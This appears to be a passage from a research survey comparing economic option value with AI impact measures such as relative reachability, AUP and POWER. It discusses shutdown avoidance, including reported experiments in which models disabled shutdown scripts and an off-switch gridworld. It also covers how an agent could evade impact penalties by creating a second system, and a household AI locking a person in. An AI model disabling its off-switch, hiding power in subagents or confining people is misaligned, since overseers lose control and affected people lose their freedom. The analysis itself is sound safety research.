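In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested shutdown avoidance by giving language models a task and arranging for a shutdown to interrupt it. Some models edited or disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish, occasionally even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Others almost always complied, and rewording the instructions could greatly change how models behaved. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some see an early form of instrumental reasoning, in which a model stays on because it could not otherwise complete its task. Others point to training that rewards finished tasks, to conflicting instructions, or to models that recognise an artificial test and act accordingly. Researchers cannot determine the cause from the behaviour alone, because a model that has only learned to remove obstacles and a model that plans to keep its options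 open would both disable the script.

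## Do these approaches measure the same thing?

These approaches measure different things, although the formulas for quasi-option value, the impact measures and POWER all include the best result someone could achieve from a given position. They differ in what they compare that result with, and in who is uncertain about what.

### The term that quasi-option value and POWER share

For a planner who has left the valley undeveloped, quasi-option value is

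QOV = E[ max over x₂ of u₂(0, x₂, θ) ] − max over x₂ of E[ u₂(0, x₂, θ) ]

This is the expected value of the best choice after learning, minus the value of the best choice made without learning. POWER averages over goals R instead of facts θ, and the agent chooses a whole policy π instead of a single action:

POWER(s, γ) = E[ max over π of G(π, s, R) ]

Here G(π, s, R) is the reward per step that policy π earns for goal R from the next step on, with later steps discounted. POWER therefore corresponds to the first term of quasi-option value, but it does not subtract what the agent could have achieved without knowing its goal.

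In one special case the missing term is easy to supply. The derivation is original here and does not come from the literature. Suppose every state has the same average reward m across all goals. An agent that has to choose its policy before it learns its goal then expects m at every step, wherever it goes, so its best policy is worth m. Subtracting this from POWER gives

POWER(s, γ) − m = E[ max over π of G(π, s, R) ] − max over π of E[ G(π, s, R) ]

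The right-hand side is the value, in reward per step, of learning the goal on arrival in s. It has the same form as quasi-option value. If rewards are uniformly random between 0 and 1, m is 1/2. In the undeveloped valley, where the agent can stay or build, POWER is 2/3, so learning the goal is worth 1/6. In the developed valley, POWER is 1/2 and learning the goal is worth nothing, because the agent has no choice left to make.

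When average rewards differ between states, measuring the value of learning requires subtracting the value of the best policy for the average reward, so POWER alone can be a poor guide. Suppose everyone knows that a developed valley earns 1 per step and an undeveloped one earns 0. POWER is 1 in both states because an agent in the undeveloped valley can build at once, but there is nothing to learn in either.

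The impact measures also contain a maximum, because reachability and attainable utility assume that the agent follows its best policy for each state or goal. But they compare this maximum between two states. Relative reachability, for example, compares the agent's current state with the state it would otherwise have been in, whereas quasi-option value compares an informed planner with an uninformed one in the same state.

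### The valley under each measure

The valley example can be written as a Markov decision process with two states, undeveloped and developed. In the undeveloped state, the agent can wait or build, and it cannot undo building. As before, building costs 1 and returns 4 or 0 with equal probability. The table covers three cases, which differ in the planner's discount factor β and in whether news about the returns will arrive before the second period.

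| | β = 0.9, news | β = 0.5, news | β = 0.9, no news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of building now | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Value of waiting | 1.35 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Economist's decision | Wait | Build | Build |
| Quasi-option value | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Simple option value | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Dixit-Pindyck option value | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative reachability penalty for building | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
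| Attainable utility penalty for building | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| POWER, undeveloped | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| POWER, developed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share of goals that favour building at once | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The relative reachability penalty is undiscounted. An agent that waits can still reach both states, while an agent that builds can reach only one, so the average loss of reachability is 1/2.

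The attainable utility penalty uses one auxiliary goal for each state, with its own discount factor of 0.9, and expresses attainable utility as reward per step. After waiting, the agent can attain 1 for the goal that rewards an undeveloped valley and 0.9 for the goal that rewards a developed one, which it would reach a step late. After building, it can attain 0 and 1 respectively. The absolute changes are 1 and 0.1, which average 0.55. The 0.1 gain for the developed-valley goal adds to the penalty because the measure counts increases as well as decreases.

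Only the economists' rows change from column to column. The penalties and POWER depend on which states the agent can reach and how quickly, and neither the news nor β affects that. So if an agent does not expect news, no single penalty weight λ can make it reproduce the economist's decisions. The first and third columns look identical to it, so it does the same in both. If the relative reachability penalty applies once, when the agent builds, the agent compares 1 − λ/2 for building now with β(1 − λ/2) for building later. It builds now if λ is below 2 and never builds if λ is above 2, so it has no reason to wait before deciding.

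An agent that does expect the news makes the right decision in all three columns without a penalty, and adding a penalty can make it choose wrongly. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, building now is worth 0.50 after the penalty, while waiting for the news and building only if it is good is worth 0.5 × ½ × (3 − 0.5) = 0.625. The agent therefore waits, although the economist would build. Fisher and Hanemann warned of much the same mistake when they objected to adding quasi-option value to a study that already models learning.

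*Metis AI* (2026), a paper on tasks that resist automation, claims that the expected-value optimisation behind most AI systems gives quasi-option value too little weight because it treats a decision as a one-off calculation. That is true of an agent whose model leaves out the news. But the planner who gets 1.35 in the first column, whom Traeger calls "fully sophisticated", also maximises expected value. This planner differs from that agent only in having a model that includes what the planner will know later. *Metis AI* also claims that irreversibility calls for a much higher threshold for action. In the second column, development is just as irreversible and the returns just as uncertain, but the planner should still build because the news arrives too late to be worth the delay.

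The last row of the table concerns an agent that already knows its goal. The agent builds at once if a developed valley earns more under that goal, and never builds if an undeveloped one does. With random goals, each case occurs half the time. Waiting leads to higher POWER than building, but it is no more likely to be optimal. The theorem that links options to optimal actions does not apply, because an agent that waits can still build later.

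### Who is uncertain, and about what

Nobody yet knows whether the valley's payoff will be 4 or 0, and the planner has to make the first decision before finding out.

With an impact measure, the designer is the one who is uncertain. The agent has a definite reward function and may know exactly what each action will earn, but the designer suspects that the function is wrong. For example, it might count the returns from developing a valley but leave out the fish in the valley's stream.

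In the power-seeking theorems, the average over goals can represent an outsider's uncertainty about the agent's goal. The agent knows its goal before its first action, so learning the goal has no value for it. Turner and colleagues stress that their results don't depend on the outsider's uncertainty, because the results also hold when the reward function is known. In that case, "most" refers only to the ways of relabelling that function.

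This difference in timing explains why the same numbers can lead to different decisions. Suppose two agents face the same valley and the same distribution of goals. The first doesn't know its goal but will learn it after one step. With uniformly random rewards, every state earns 1/2 on average. This agent should wait, because waiting loses no expected reward and leaves it with a POWER of 2/3 instead of 1/2. The second agent already knows its goal and should build in half of all cases.

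People can also be uncertain about their own values. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models an agent that first treats an act as a single option and then, on reflection, divides it into finer acts that it can choose between. A planner might realise that "develop the valley" could mean a lodge or a mine. If one is worth 3 and the other −1, but the planner doesn't yet know which is which, an even mixture is worth 1. After working out which is better, the planner can choose it and get 3. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the expected value of such reflection is always positive, and it compares the result to option value. As in the derivation above, the gain is the expected maximum minus an average. But in the earlier valley example, the planner has the choice from the start and only learns by waiting, whereas here the planner gains both the choice and the knowledge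 through reflection.

The three approaches account for the benefit lost by waiting in different ways. The economist subtracts it directly. At β = 0.9, postponing a project worth 1 loses 0.10, which the planner weighs against the 0.45 gained by learning. In an impact measure, the loss appears in the task reward rather than in the penalty, and λ sets the weight of one against the other. An agent that knows its goal counts all the reward it would lose by waiting, but POWER is an average over many goals, so it does not measure the loss under the agent's actual goal.

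### Why a designer might still want the penalty

Economic option value calculations take the payoffs as given. An agent that applied the economist's rule perfectly to a reward function that omitted the fish would destroy them at whatever time was optimal under that function. Impact measures may look crude by comparison, but a penalty that does not depend on the stated payoffs still offers some protection when those payoffs are wrong.

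The penalty can help in two ways, and only the second involves the value of an option. First, the designer may think that large changes are usually bad. If the reward function omits fish worth 1.5, building is really worth −0.5, and an agent that never builds has avoided a loss even if nobody ever corrects it. The penalty then acts as a rough correction to the project's net present value. Second, the designer may expect to notice the mistake and give the agent a better reward function. An intact valley is then valuable because the corrected agent can still decide what to do with it.

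AUP was designed with correction in mind. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, judges the agent by its performance over all the rounds in which the designers correct its reward function. Those corrections are the learning that the economists' theory requires, but the AUP formula doesn't include them, so the penalty doesn't depend on when, or whether, the designers will make them.

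Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, added the corrections to the model. A human knows the true reward function and reveals it at some random time t. Until then the agent knows only the distribution of possible reward functions. They compare this agent to a taxi driver without a passenger, who does well to wait somewhere convenient for many possible trips. They prove that the agent's expected reward per step is

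(1 − γ) · E[ Σ from i = 0 to t of γⁱ · R̄(sᵢ) ] + E[ γᵗ⁺¹ · POWER(sₜ, γ) ]

where sᵢ is the state at step i and R̄ is the average of the possible reward functions. The first part is what the agent expects to earn up to the time of the correction, and the second is how well placed it will be afterwards. If R̄ is the same in every state, the agent expects to earn the same before the correction whatever it does, and the best policy is the one that maximises the discounted POWER it will have when the correction comes. This is the same condition as in the derivation above.

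To apply this game to the valley, suppose a developed valley earns either 3 at every step or −1 at every step, with equal odds, and an undeveloped one earns 0. With γ = 0.9, building now is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the agent learns the true reward while the valley is still undeveloped, it builds only if the reward is 3, for a gain of 27, so its expected value at that moment is 13.5. Waiting is better if the expected discount factor for the time until the correction is above 9/13.5, or 2/3, the same threshold Traeger found for the planner. If the designers have a constant chance of correcting the agent at each step, the agent should wait if that chance is above 2/9, or an average delay of less than 4.5 steps.

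Turner and colleagues also show that, with a constant chance p of correction, the agent can solve the game by maximising a reward that looks much like AUP:

R̄(s) − (p / (1 − p)) · E[ V*(b) − V*(s) ]

Here b is the state the agent would be in if it had done nothing from the start, and E averages over the possible reward functions. In the valley, building earns 1 per step on average and lowers the average attainable value from 13.5 to 10, a loss of 3.5. At p = 2/9 the weight is 2/7, so the penalty is 3.5 × 2/7 = 1, which cancels the earnings.

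This gives the penalty weight, λ, a clearer meaning. In his thesis, Turner says that λ loosely expresses how far the designers think the reward function may be wrong. In the game, doubts about the reward function determine the size of the loss, and the weight depends on how soon a correction is likely. The weight approaches zero as p does, so an agent that nobody will correct should maximise the average reward. Similarly, quasi-option value is zero when no new information will arrive.

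The game's penalty still doesn't fully match AUP's. It averages over goals the designers consider plausible, while AUP can use random ones. It also lets gains in attainable value offset losses, whereas AUP penalises both. Turner and colleagues say they have not derived any existing impact measure as a solution to their game, and that the choice of baseline and the treatment of gains remain unsettled.

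They tested AUP in two of the earlier gridworlds by correcting the agent after ten steps and scoring its results under a new goal. In the world with the crate, AUP beat an agent without a penalty for 78 percent of 1,000 random goals. In the world with the pacing human, it won for only 49 percent, and they could not explain the difference. When the new goal penalised the side effect, AUP scored 472 points more than the other agent in the crate world and 495 more in the human world. When they reversed that goal to reward the side effect, AUP had kept that option open too, and it scored only 2 and 20 points less.

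The model assumes that the agent's actions don't affect when the correction happens. Turner and colleagues point out that a real agent might prevent the correction, or move so far away that people can't easily reach it. A planner waiting for news about a valley doesn't pose a comparable problem, because the planner gains nothing by keeping the news away.

### Tastes that a person does not have yet

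Each of these measures needs a rule for how much each option counts. Economic option value weights outcomes by their probability and payoff. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, and so does POWER with uniformly random rewards. In separate work, economists and philosophers have asked whether one can value a set of options without knowing what someone will want from it.

*Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the proceedings of a meeting at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, describes a 1962 paper by the economist Tjalling Koopmans as an attempt to express a present preference for flexibility in future preferences. For example, a planner might choose machinery that suits many kinds of production even though other machinery would be cheaper if future production were already known.

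Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied a person who first chooses a set of options and later picks one item from it. Suppose a diner has to choose a restaurant today for dinner tomorrow. One serves only fish, one only steak, and one both. The diner will want fish or steak with equal odds, and gets 10 from the right dish and 0 from the wrong one. Either of the single-dish restaurants is worth 5, and the one that serves both is worth 10. A person who already knew tomorrow's taste would gain nothing from the longer menu. Kreps gave conditions under which a person's choices between menus look as if the person valued each menu A by the formula

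W(A) = Σ pₖ · max over x in A of uₖ(x)

Here uₖ is a taste the person may have later, and pₖ is its weight. POWER has the same form, with the futures the agent can bring about from its present state as the menu and each reward function as a possible taste.

Kreps inferred a person's tastes from their choices, whereas the POWER measure of Turner and colleagues starts from a distribution of goals that the modeller selects. In Kreps's model, different collections of tastes can explain the same choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, obtained an essentially unique set of possible tastes by letting the person choose from a richer range of menus. They also allowed for people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves by limiting their options, such as a dieter who prefers a restaurant without desserts. POWER cannot represent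 this preference because an additional option never lowers the maximum attainable value.

Economists have also read Kreps's model as a description of unforeseen contingencies, in which a person values flexibility because something they can't yet describe may happen. A designer who can't list every accident in advance is in a similar position. But a person's choices between menus reveal something about what that person cares about, unlike an auxiliary goal drawn at random.

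Even a complete record of choices may leave the weights ambiguous. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) notes that earlier models cannot separate how likely a future taste is from how strong it will be. Suppose the chance that the diner wants fish falls from a half to a quarter, but the value of fish when the diner wants it rises from 10 to 20. If the chance of wanting steak stays at a half, and the diner otherwise wants neither dish, every menu has the same expected value as before. Sadowski separates likelihood from strength by letting the choice of menu depend on information. The weight on an auxiliary goal in AUP has the same ambiguity. A designer may give a goal a high weight because it is likely to be the correct one, or because a mistake about it would be very harmful.

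An agent in a Markov decision process often cannot choose its set of options directly, because chance helps determine which state it reaches. Nehring (1999) covers this case by studying choices that lead to different sets of options depending on what happens. He characterises a person who prefers more opportunities in expectation. Such a person resembles an agent that picks the action with the highest expected POWER.

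In 1984, Robert Jones and Joseph Ostroy defined one position as more flexible than another if it lets a person move to more positions later at any given cost. They showed that people who expect their beliefs to change more have reason to choose more flexible positions. In their model, as in Arrow and Fisher's, flexibility becomes more valuable when there is more to learn. The impact penalties in the table do not tie the value of flexibility to learning.

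### Ninety-nine colours of paint

In 1990, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu examined how to rank sets of options by the freedom of choice they offer, regardless of what the person choosing wants. They proposed three conditions: all single-option sets offer the same freedom, two options offer more freedom than either one alone, and adding the same new option to two sets does not change which offers more. The only ranking that meets all three conditions is by the number of options in each set.

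In simple cases, the AI measures follow this rule. In a deterministic world, empowerment depends only on how many states the agent can reach. In the same setting, undiscounted relative reachability is the share of all states that the agent could reach from the baseline state but not from its current one. With uniformly random rewards, POWER rises with the number of permanent outcomes the agent can choose from.

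A measure of total options can miss a loss if new options offset it. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that destroys the sushi on a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place. The agent's empowerment may not change, because it has lost some reachable states and gained others. Relative reachability counts losses, so it would still penalise the loss of the sushi, but it gives that loss the same weight as the loss of any other state.

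The philosopher and economist Amartya Sen objected to Pattanaik and Xu's rule because it ignores what the options are. By their count, a choice between three dreadful lives offers as much freedom as a choice between three good ones. Gaining a trivial option also does not make a person much freer. Sen argued that judging how much freedom a set of options offers requires considering which of them people have reason to value.

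A small change to the valley shows how far this objection applies to the AI measures. Suppose the developed valley has a lodge that can be painted any of 99 colours, and repainted at any time. The economist's figures do not change unless someone values the choice of colour. But there are now 100 states, and building rules out only one, so the relative reachability penalty for building falls from 0.50 to 0.01. POWER with uniformly random rewards is 0.9901 in the undeveloped valley and 0.99 in the developed one, so building reduces it by almost nothing. An agent that knows its goal now builds at once for 99 percent of random goals, because the best state is almost always one of the colours.

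A designer can restore the penalty for building to 0.50 by weighting the states, with one half on the wild valley and the other half shared among the colours. POWER also returns to 2/3 and 1/2 if the modeller uses only goals that reward every colour equally. Both changes require someone to judge that the paint colour doesn't matter and the wild valley does, because that judgement can't be derived from the measure.

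The same fix does not work for the theorems about most reward functions, because they count every relabelling of a goal. For example, suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 to the wild valley and 0 to everything else. Its relabellings include 99 goals that give a reward of 1 to a single colour of paint, and each counts as much as the original.

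## Whose options does an option-preserving AI keep open?

A designer can give more weight to preserving a wild valley than to preserving a choice of paint colours without settling who gets to choose. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) both leave the choice with the AI, because they measure only what the AI's own policies could achieve. A state that only the AI can bring about therefore counts as preserved, even if the AI would never bring it about for anyone else.

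### A person behind a locked door

The following example does not come from the literature. A household AI looks after a flat with four rooms and holds the only key. The person who lives there is in the study and can walk into any other room. The door of the room the person is in can be open, locked, or permanently jammed because the AI has broken the key in the lock. Four rooms and three door conditions make 12 states. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the person goes to any room the AI suggests as long as the door is open.

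The AI now locks the study door and keeps the key. It can unlock the door at any time, so it can still reach all 12 states, and undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of zero. But the person can reach only one room instead of four, unless the AI opens the door when asked.

| What the AI does | Rooms open to the person | States the AI can reach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the door open | 4 | 12 | 0 |
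| Locks it and opens it on request | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Locks it and never opens it | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Jams it | 1 | 1 | 11/12 |

An AI that controls a door gets the same impact penalty whether it acts as a helpful doorkeeper or a jailer. The penalty is high only if the door jams, because the AI can then no longer change anything, even though a door the AI will never open is no better than a jammed one for the person inside.

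Discounting makes little difference. At γ = 0.9, the penalty is 0.07 for locking the door and 0.79 for jamming it. The 0.07 arises because letting the person out would take one extra step, whether or not the AI plans to do so. AUP gives a similar result. Turner and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.996 in their gridworlds, so an agent's attainable utility is at most 250 for a goal with rewards between 0 and 1. Locking the door changes the AI's attainable utility for any such goal by at most 1.

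In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier work on side effects considered only how an agent's actions would affect its own future abilities. They describe an agent that takes a tool from a shared shed and keeps it for its whole shift, long after it has finished using it. The agent loses none of its own options, but anyone else who needs the tool has to wait. In their test world, agents also need a key to enter the factory, and there is only one. They add that an effect that is good for one agent may be bad for another, so a designer can't classify side effects without considering whom they affect.

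Heitzig and Potham (2026) note in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that AUP and reachability measures quantify what an AI's actions rule out from the AI's perspective, but not what humans can do. In their own measure, a person's ability to attain a goal depends on how the AI will actually behave. This is the difference between the second and third rows of the table.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, focus on bystanders, people whom an assistant affects but does not serve. In their example, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, and the rest of the team struggles to find a place to work together. They point out that a state can remain reachable even when only other agents or outside forces can bring it about. A reachability measure therefore registers no change if an assistant weakens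 a bystander's influence without making any state unreachable.

Krakovna and colleagues' argument about future tasks partly supports counting the AI's abilities. If the AI does whatever people ask, its options are also theirs, just as a person with a reliable doorkeeper is hardly worse off than a person with a key. But this is true only for the people whose requests the AI follows. Only the manager, not the rest of the team, can tell the scheduling assistant to release a meeting room. Similarly, the person in the study may not be the one who gives the household AI its tasks.

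### Turner's case for limiting the AI's own power

Turner agrees that people's abilities are what matters. He describes impact as a change in our ability to get what we want. He illustrates the difference between having an option and depending on someone else for it with the example of a settler whose land a stronger rival seizes and fortifies. The rival could still hand the land back, but the settler can do very little with it. Turner nevertheless proposes to protect people by limiting changes in the AI's own abilities.

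Turner argues that few goals reward harm for its own sake. An AI with the wrong goal is more likely to harm people by taking control away from them, because control would help it achieve that goal. If the penalty for gaining power is greater than the benefit, the AI no longer has this reason to take control, and people keep roughly the abilities they had. The argument rests on what Turner calls the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which holds that goals that conflict with people's tend to make catastrophic behaviour optimal because gaining power is useful.

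If this is right, the AI can leave people's options intact without knowing who they are or what they want. Measuring human abilities directly would require a model of humans, which is hard to specify. Designers would also have to decide how to treat improvements, because a penalty on any change in what people can do would discourage the AI from helping them.

The argument works only if the penalty counts gains. Suppose the household AI does not have the key yet, and a caretaker is about to take it away for good. With the key, the AI can bring about all 12 situations, but without it, only the four in which the door is open. An undiscounted penalty that counts gains as well as losses is therefore 8/12 for taking the key. Relative reachability as Krakovna and colleagues published it gives a penalty of zero, however many keys the AI acquires, because acquiring a key makes no situation harder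 to bring about.

Counting gains protects the person by discouraging the AI from getting the key, but it does not help if the AI already has one, because locking the door then neither increases nor reduces what the AI could do. In practice, people give AI systems the access those systems need to do their jobs, and a household AI may well need a key.

The AI would still need a motive for locking the person in. The conjecture suggests that this motive would usually be power, but the AI's task can also supply one. If the AI is rewarded for clean floors and the person keeps walking mud through the flat, locking them in the study keeps the other floors clean. This earns the AI a little more reward without giving it any general power.

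Turner makes exceptions to the conjecture for goals that value harm itself and for accidents, such as an AI that mismanages a power grid and sets off a nuclear war. He also considers a single capable AI and leaves aside harm that builds up as many people deploy similar systems. He accepts that a penalty on power restrains an AI with good aims as much as one with bad aims, so people could not use such an AI to stop other dangerous systems if that required a great deal of power.

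The AI's abilities are a better proxy for people's when a change affects both in the same way. A broken vase is a loss to both, so a measure of the AI's abilities will register much of it. The proxy is weaker if the AI and the people have different needs. Turner gives the example of a flooded forest, where deer can no longer survive but fish can. An AI that doesn't eat or breathe could be like the fish. The proxy fails completely when the AI keeps an ability and denies it to others, as with the study door or the locked bundle of files on the shared drive.

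### When the power belongs to another system

Stuart Armstrong raised a different objection, which applies even if Turner is right about why AI systems would harm people. The penalty measures what one agent could do. If that agent creates a second system, the penalty counts the second system's abilities only where they change what the first agent can do. The first agent could in principle keep its own measured ability at the baseline while the second system gained power and pursued the same goal.

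Suppose the agent could attain 10 for some auxiliary goal after doing nothing, and could still attain 10 after creating the second system. If the two together could attain 50, their combined ability has risen by 40. The AUP penalty for that goal is still zero, because the value the agent itself can attain has not changed.

Losses are harder to hide this way. Two systems that cooperate fully can do at least as much as the agent can when the second system simply follows its design. So if the agent's attainable utility has fallen by no more than 2, the pair's can't have fallen by more than 2. Armstrong therefore thinks that created systems undermine the purpose of AUP much more than that of relative reachability. Relative reachability is meant to ensure that the agent can still reach many states, and a second system doesn't interfere with that. But this does little for the people in the flat,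 since relative reachability never limited the AI's power.

Turner had meanwhile suggested replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task. An agent usually wants power because it would help with the task, so a penalty for becoming better able to do the task should remove the incentive. The agent should also find it difficult to improve its prospects at the task without incurring the penalty, because both concern the same goal. Armstrong replied that the problem remains if an agent can restrict its own future actions. The penalty depends on the best the agent could do from now on, and such restrictions change that without weakening anything the agent has created. Turner largely agreed, although he expected that a better design might still solve the problem.

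A designer might try to treat the agent and everything it creates as one system, but Armstrong considers this very difficult to specify. A copy of the agent running on another computer would presumably count as part of the system, but it is less clear whether a short script the agent wrote or a contractor it hired should count. This question has to be answered because the proxy argument protects people only if the measure covers all the power the agent can direct towards its goal.

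### The option to stay switched on

An AI that shuts down loses all its other options, at least until someone restarts it. If people want to switch it off, their option to do so conflicts with its option to continue. An option-preserving measure has to favour one or the other, and the choice of baseline largely determines which.

Turner and colleagues tested this in a gridworld they called Correction. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, but it shuts down after two steps unless it first moves onto an off-switch and disables it. It can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is for it to fail at its task. Disabling the switch carries a performance penalty of 2 that the agent doesn't see. Two of the agents, one with no impact penalty and one using a "model-free" version of AUP, learned by trial and error. The others had a perfect model of the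 environment and planned nine steps ahead.

| Agent | Compares its abilities with | Counts gains | Leaves the switch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Doing nothing from now on | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Doing nothing from the start | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Doing nothing from now on | No | No |
| Relative reachability | Doing nothing from the start | No | No |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | The starting state | Yes | No |
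| Model-free AUP | Doing nothing for one step | Yes | No |
| No penalty | Nothing | No | No |

The first four agents predict that they will shut down if they do nothing, so staying on is a gain over that baseline. The two that count gains therefore receive a large penalty for disabling the switch, while the two that count only losses receive none.

The next two agents count gains, but in their baselines the agent is still on. It is on in the starting state, so staying on isn't a gain. Model-free AUP looks only one step ahead, and after one step of doing nothing the agent is still on and can still disable the switch. In a simplified calculation with one auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is on, Turner and colleagues find that disabling the switch incurs a penalty of only 1. If the baseline were being off, the penalty would be 1 / (1 − γ), or 250 at the discount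 factor they used.

The same weakness affects any power the AI could take at any moment. If the caretaker leaves the key on a hook, an AI that does nothing now can still take it a minute later. A comparison that allows for this treats the AI as if it practically has the key already, so taking it incurs almost no penalty. The inaction rollouts described earlier help only if the opportunity disappears during the predicted inaction, as it does in Correction because the agent shuts down.

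Raising the penalty weight λ would make the last two versions of AUP leave the off-switch alone, but it would also keep them from completing the task. They leave the switch alone only if λ is greater than 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty for finishing equals λ. With λ above 1, that penalty exceeds the reward of 1, and model-free AUP never reached the goal in any of the gridworlds where doing so ended the episode.

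The choice of baseline can give an AI a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose the AI can attain a value of 10 for some goal while it is on and 0 when it is off. If the baseline is an AI that is on, the impact measure penalizes the AI by 10 for allowing the shutdown and not at all for preventing it. If the baseline is an AI that is off, allowing the shutdown carries no penalty, and preventing it carries a penalty of 10 as long as the measure penalizes gains as well as losses. Both baselines preserve options, but only the second leaves people with the option to switch the AI off.

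Turner and colleagues count gains for this reason. An AI that hid in a factory to avoid being switched off would remain able to pursue the correct goal, but people would find it much harder to give it that goal. The researchers also want to keep an AI from switching itself off without being asked. AUP discourages this too, since an AI that would otherwise have stayed on loses abilities by shutting down.

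The protection depends on what the AI expects. In one of Turner's examples, an agent believes there is a 95 percent chance that a human will try to switch it off. If it stays on, it can attain 1 for each of three auxiliary goals. The average penalty for disabling the switch, before scaling, is 0.95. If the agent instead puts the chance at 0.1 percent, the penalty is 0.001. Turner points out that the penalty rises again once the agent sees the human reach for the switch, but that is too late if the agent has already removed the switch for some minor reason, such as shortening its route across the room. The agents in Correction knew exactly when the shutdown would come, so the test doesn't show how AUP would perform when a shutdown is possible but seems unlikely.

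### Why an AI might want people to stay capable

Gallow points out that an agent might lose some of its own options by disempowering people, which gives a reason for hope that doesn't depend on a penalty. An AI can trade with people, learn from them or ask for their help only while they are able to act. If it can disempower them later but can't reverse this, it has the same kind of reason to wait as the planner with the undeveloped valley.

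Suppose that disempowering people would save an AI 1 unit of effort, but that it has a one-in-ten chance of later needing them for something worth 20 units. Keeping them capable is then worth 2 units to the AI in expectation, more than the effort it would save, so it should not disempower them. An AI that kept its options open, as the power-seeking theorems describe, could therefore preserve people's abilities as a side effect.

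This reason is only as strong as the AI's need for people. If machines could do 90 percent of what the AI might want from them, people's abilities would be worth 0.2 to it instead of 2, and it would do better to push them aside. The same would be true if the AI learned that it would never need them, so the learning that makes it worthwhile for the planner to wait could remove the AI's reason to wait.

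People who can act may also compete with the AI for resources or switch it off, so keeping them capable can reduce the AI's options as well as preserve them. Gallow's point weakens the claim that an agent that values its own options must want to disempower humanity, but it doesn't establish that such an agent would want people to be free.

The argument also counts more strongly against killing people than against confining them. The AI with the key can let the person out of the study whenever it needs their help and lock the door again afterwards. Leaving the door open would give the AI no new options, and it would let the person reach the off-switch.

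## Can an AI be built to preserve people's options instead of its own?

Researchers have proposed several objectives that give an AI credit for what people can do, so an open study door counts for more than a locked one even if the AI could unlock it at any time. Depending on the proposal, the objective measures the reward people will collect, the number of states they can reach, their control over what happens, or the goals they could attain. All of the proposals need information about people that relative reachability and AUP don't need.

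### Returning the key

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the agent a bonus when it finishes its task. If it finishes in state s, its last step earns

α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s)

Here r is the agent's own reward for the step. Each V is a guess about how much reward someone else will collect from s onwards, and P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. The "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how much weight the agent gives to other people's reward.

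They tested the idea in the world with the single factory key. In one version, two agents work at the same time, and the second can't finish without the key. As they work, the first agent receives a share α₂ of the second's reward.

| Caring coefficient α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
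| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. Returning the key loses the first agent 1 point and saves the second 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. Letting the second agent go first moves 8 points from the first agent to the second, which is worthwhile only if the second agent's points count for more than the first's. In another version, where the second agent arrives later, a high coefficient made the first agent carry extra wood to the factory for its successor, even though the successor could have fetched the wood itself and lost no more points.

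The designer also has to decide how to combine the guesses. In one test, several players want to use a doll, and the agent chooses where to leave it. An agent rewarded for the average outcome puts the doll near most of the players. An agent rewarded for the worst outcome places it to shorten the longest walk any player has to make. If only losses from the starting position count, the agent doesn't move the doll, because moving it would make one player worse off.

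An agent that cares about one person can restrict another. In a different test, a gardener loses 20 points whenever someone walks through the garden on the shortest path to the exit. With a coefficient of 1 for the gardener, the agent walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces another agent to take the long way too.

This bonus measures the reward others will receive, so a person with one very rewarding option can score higher than a person with many ordinary ones. Calculating it also requires realistic estimates of other people's future rewards, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not address how to get them. An agent that has made others worse off may avoid finishing its task, because it receives the bonus only at the end.

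### Counting what another person can do

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, designed an agent to help others without knowing their goals. Their agent tries to maximise the number of states another agent can reach, for example by opening a door. They evaluated it in three environments where the other agent could succeed only with help.

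For the person in the study, this measure is four if the door is open and one if the AI keeps it locked. But Yang and colleagues point out that the measure depends only on which states the other agent can end up in, not on that agent's actions. If the AI wheeled the person into a room picked at random, all four rooms would still be possible, even though the person had no choice.

Empowerment captures this difference when a designer applies it to a person instead of the AI. It is the largest possible value of the mutual information between the person's action A and the later state S′:

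I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H(S′) measures in bits how varied the outcomes are, and H(S′ | A) measures how uncertain the outcome remains to someone who knows the action. The difference is 2 − 0 = 2 bits for a person who walks to each of the four rooms equally often, and 2 − 2 = 0 bits for a person whom the AI wheels around at random.

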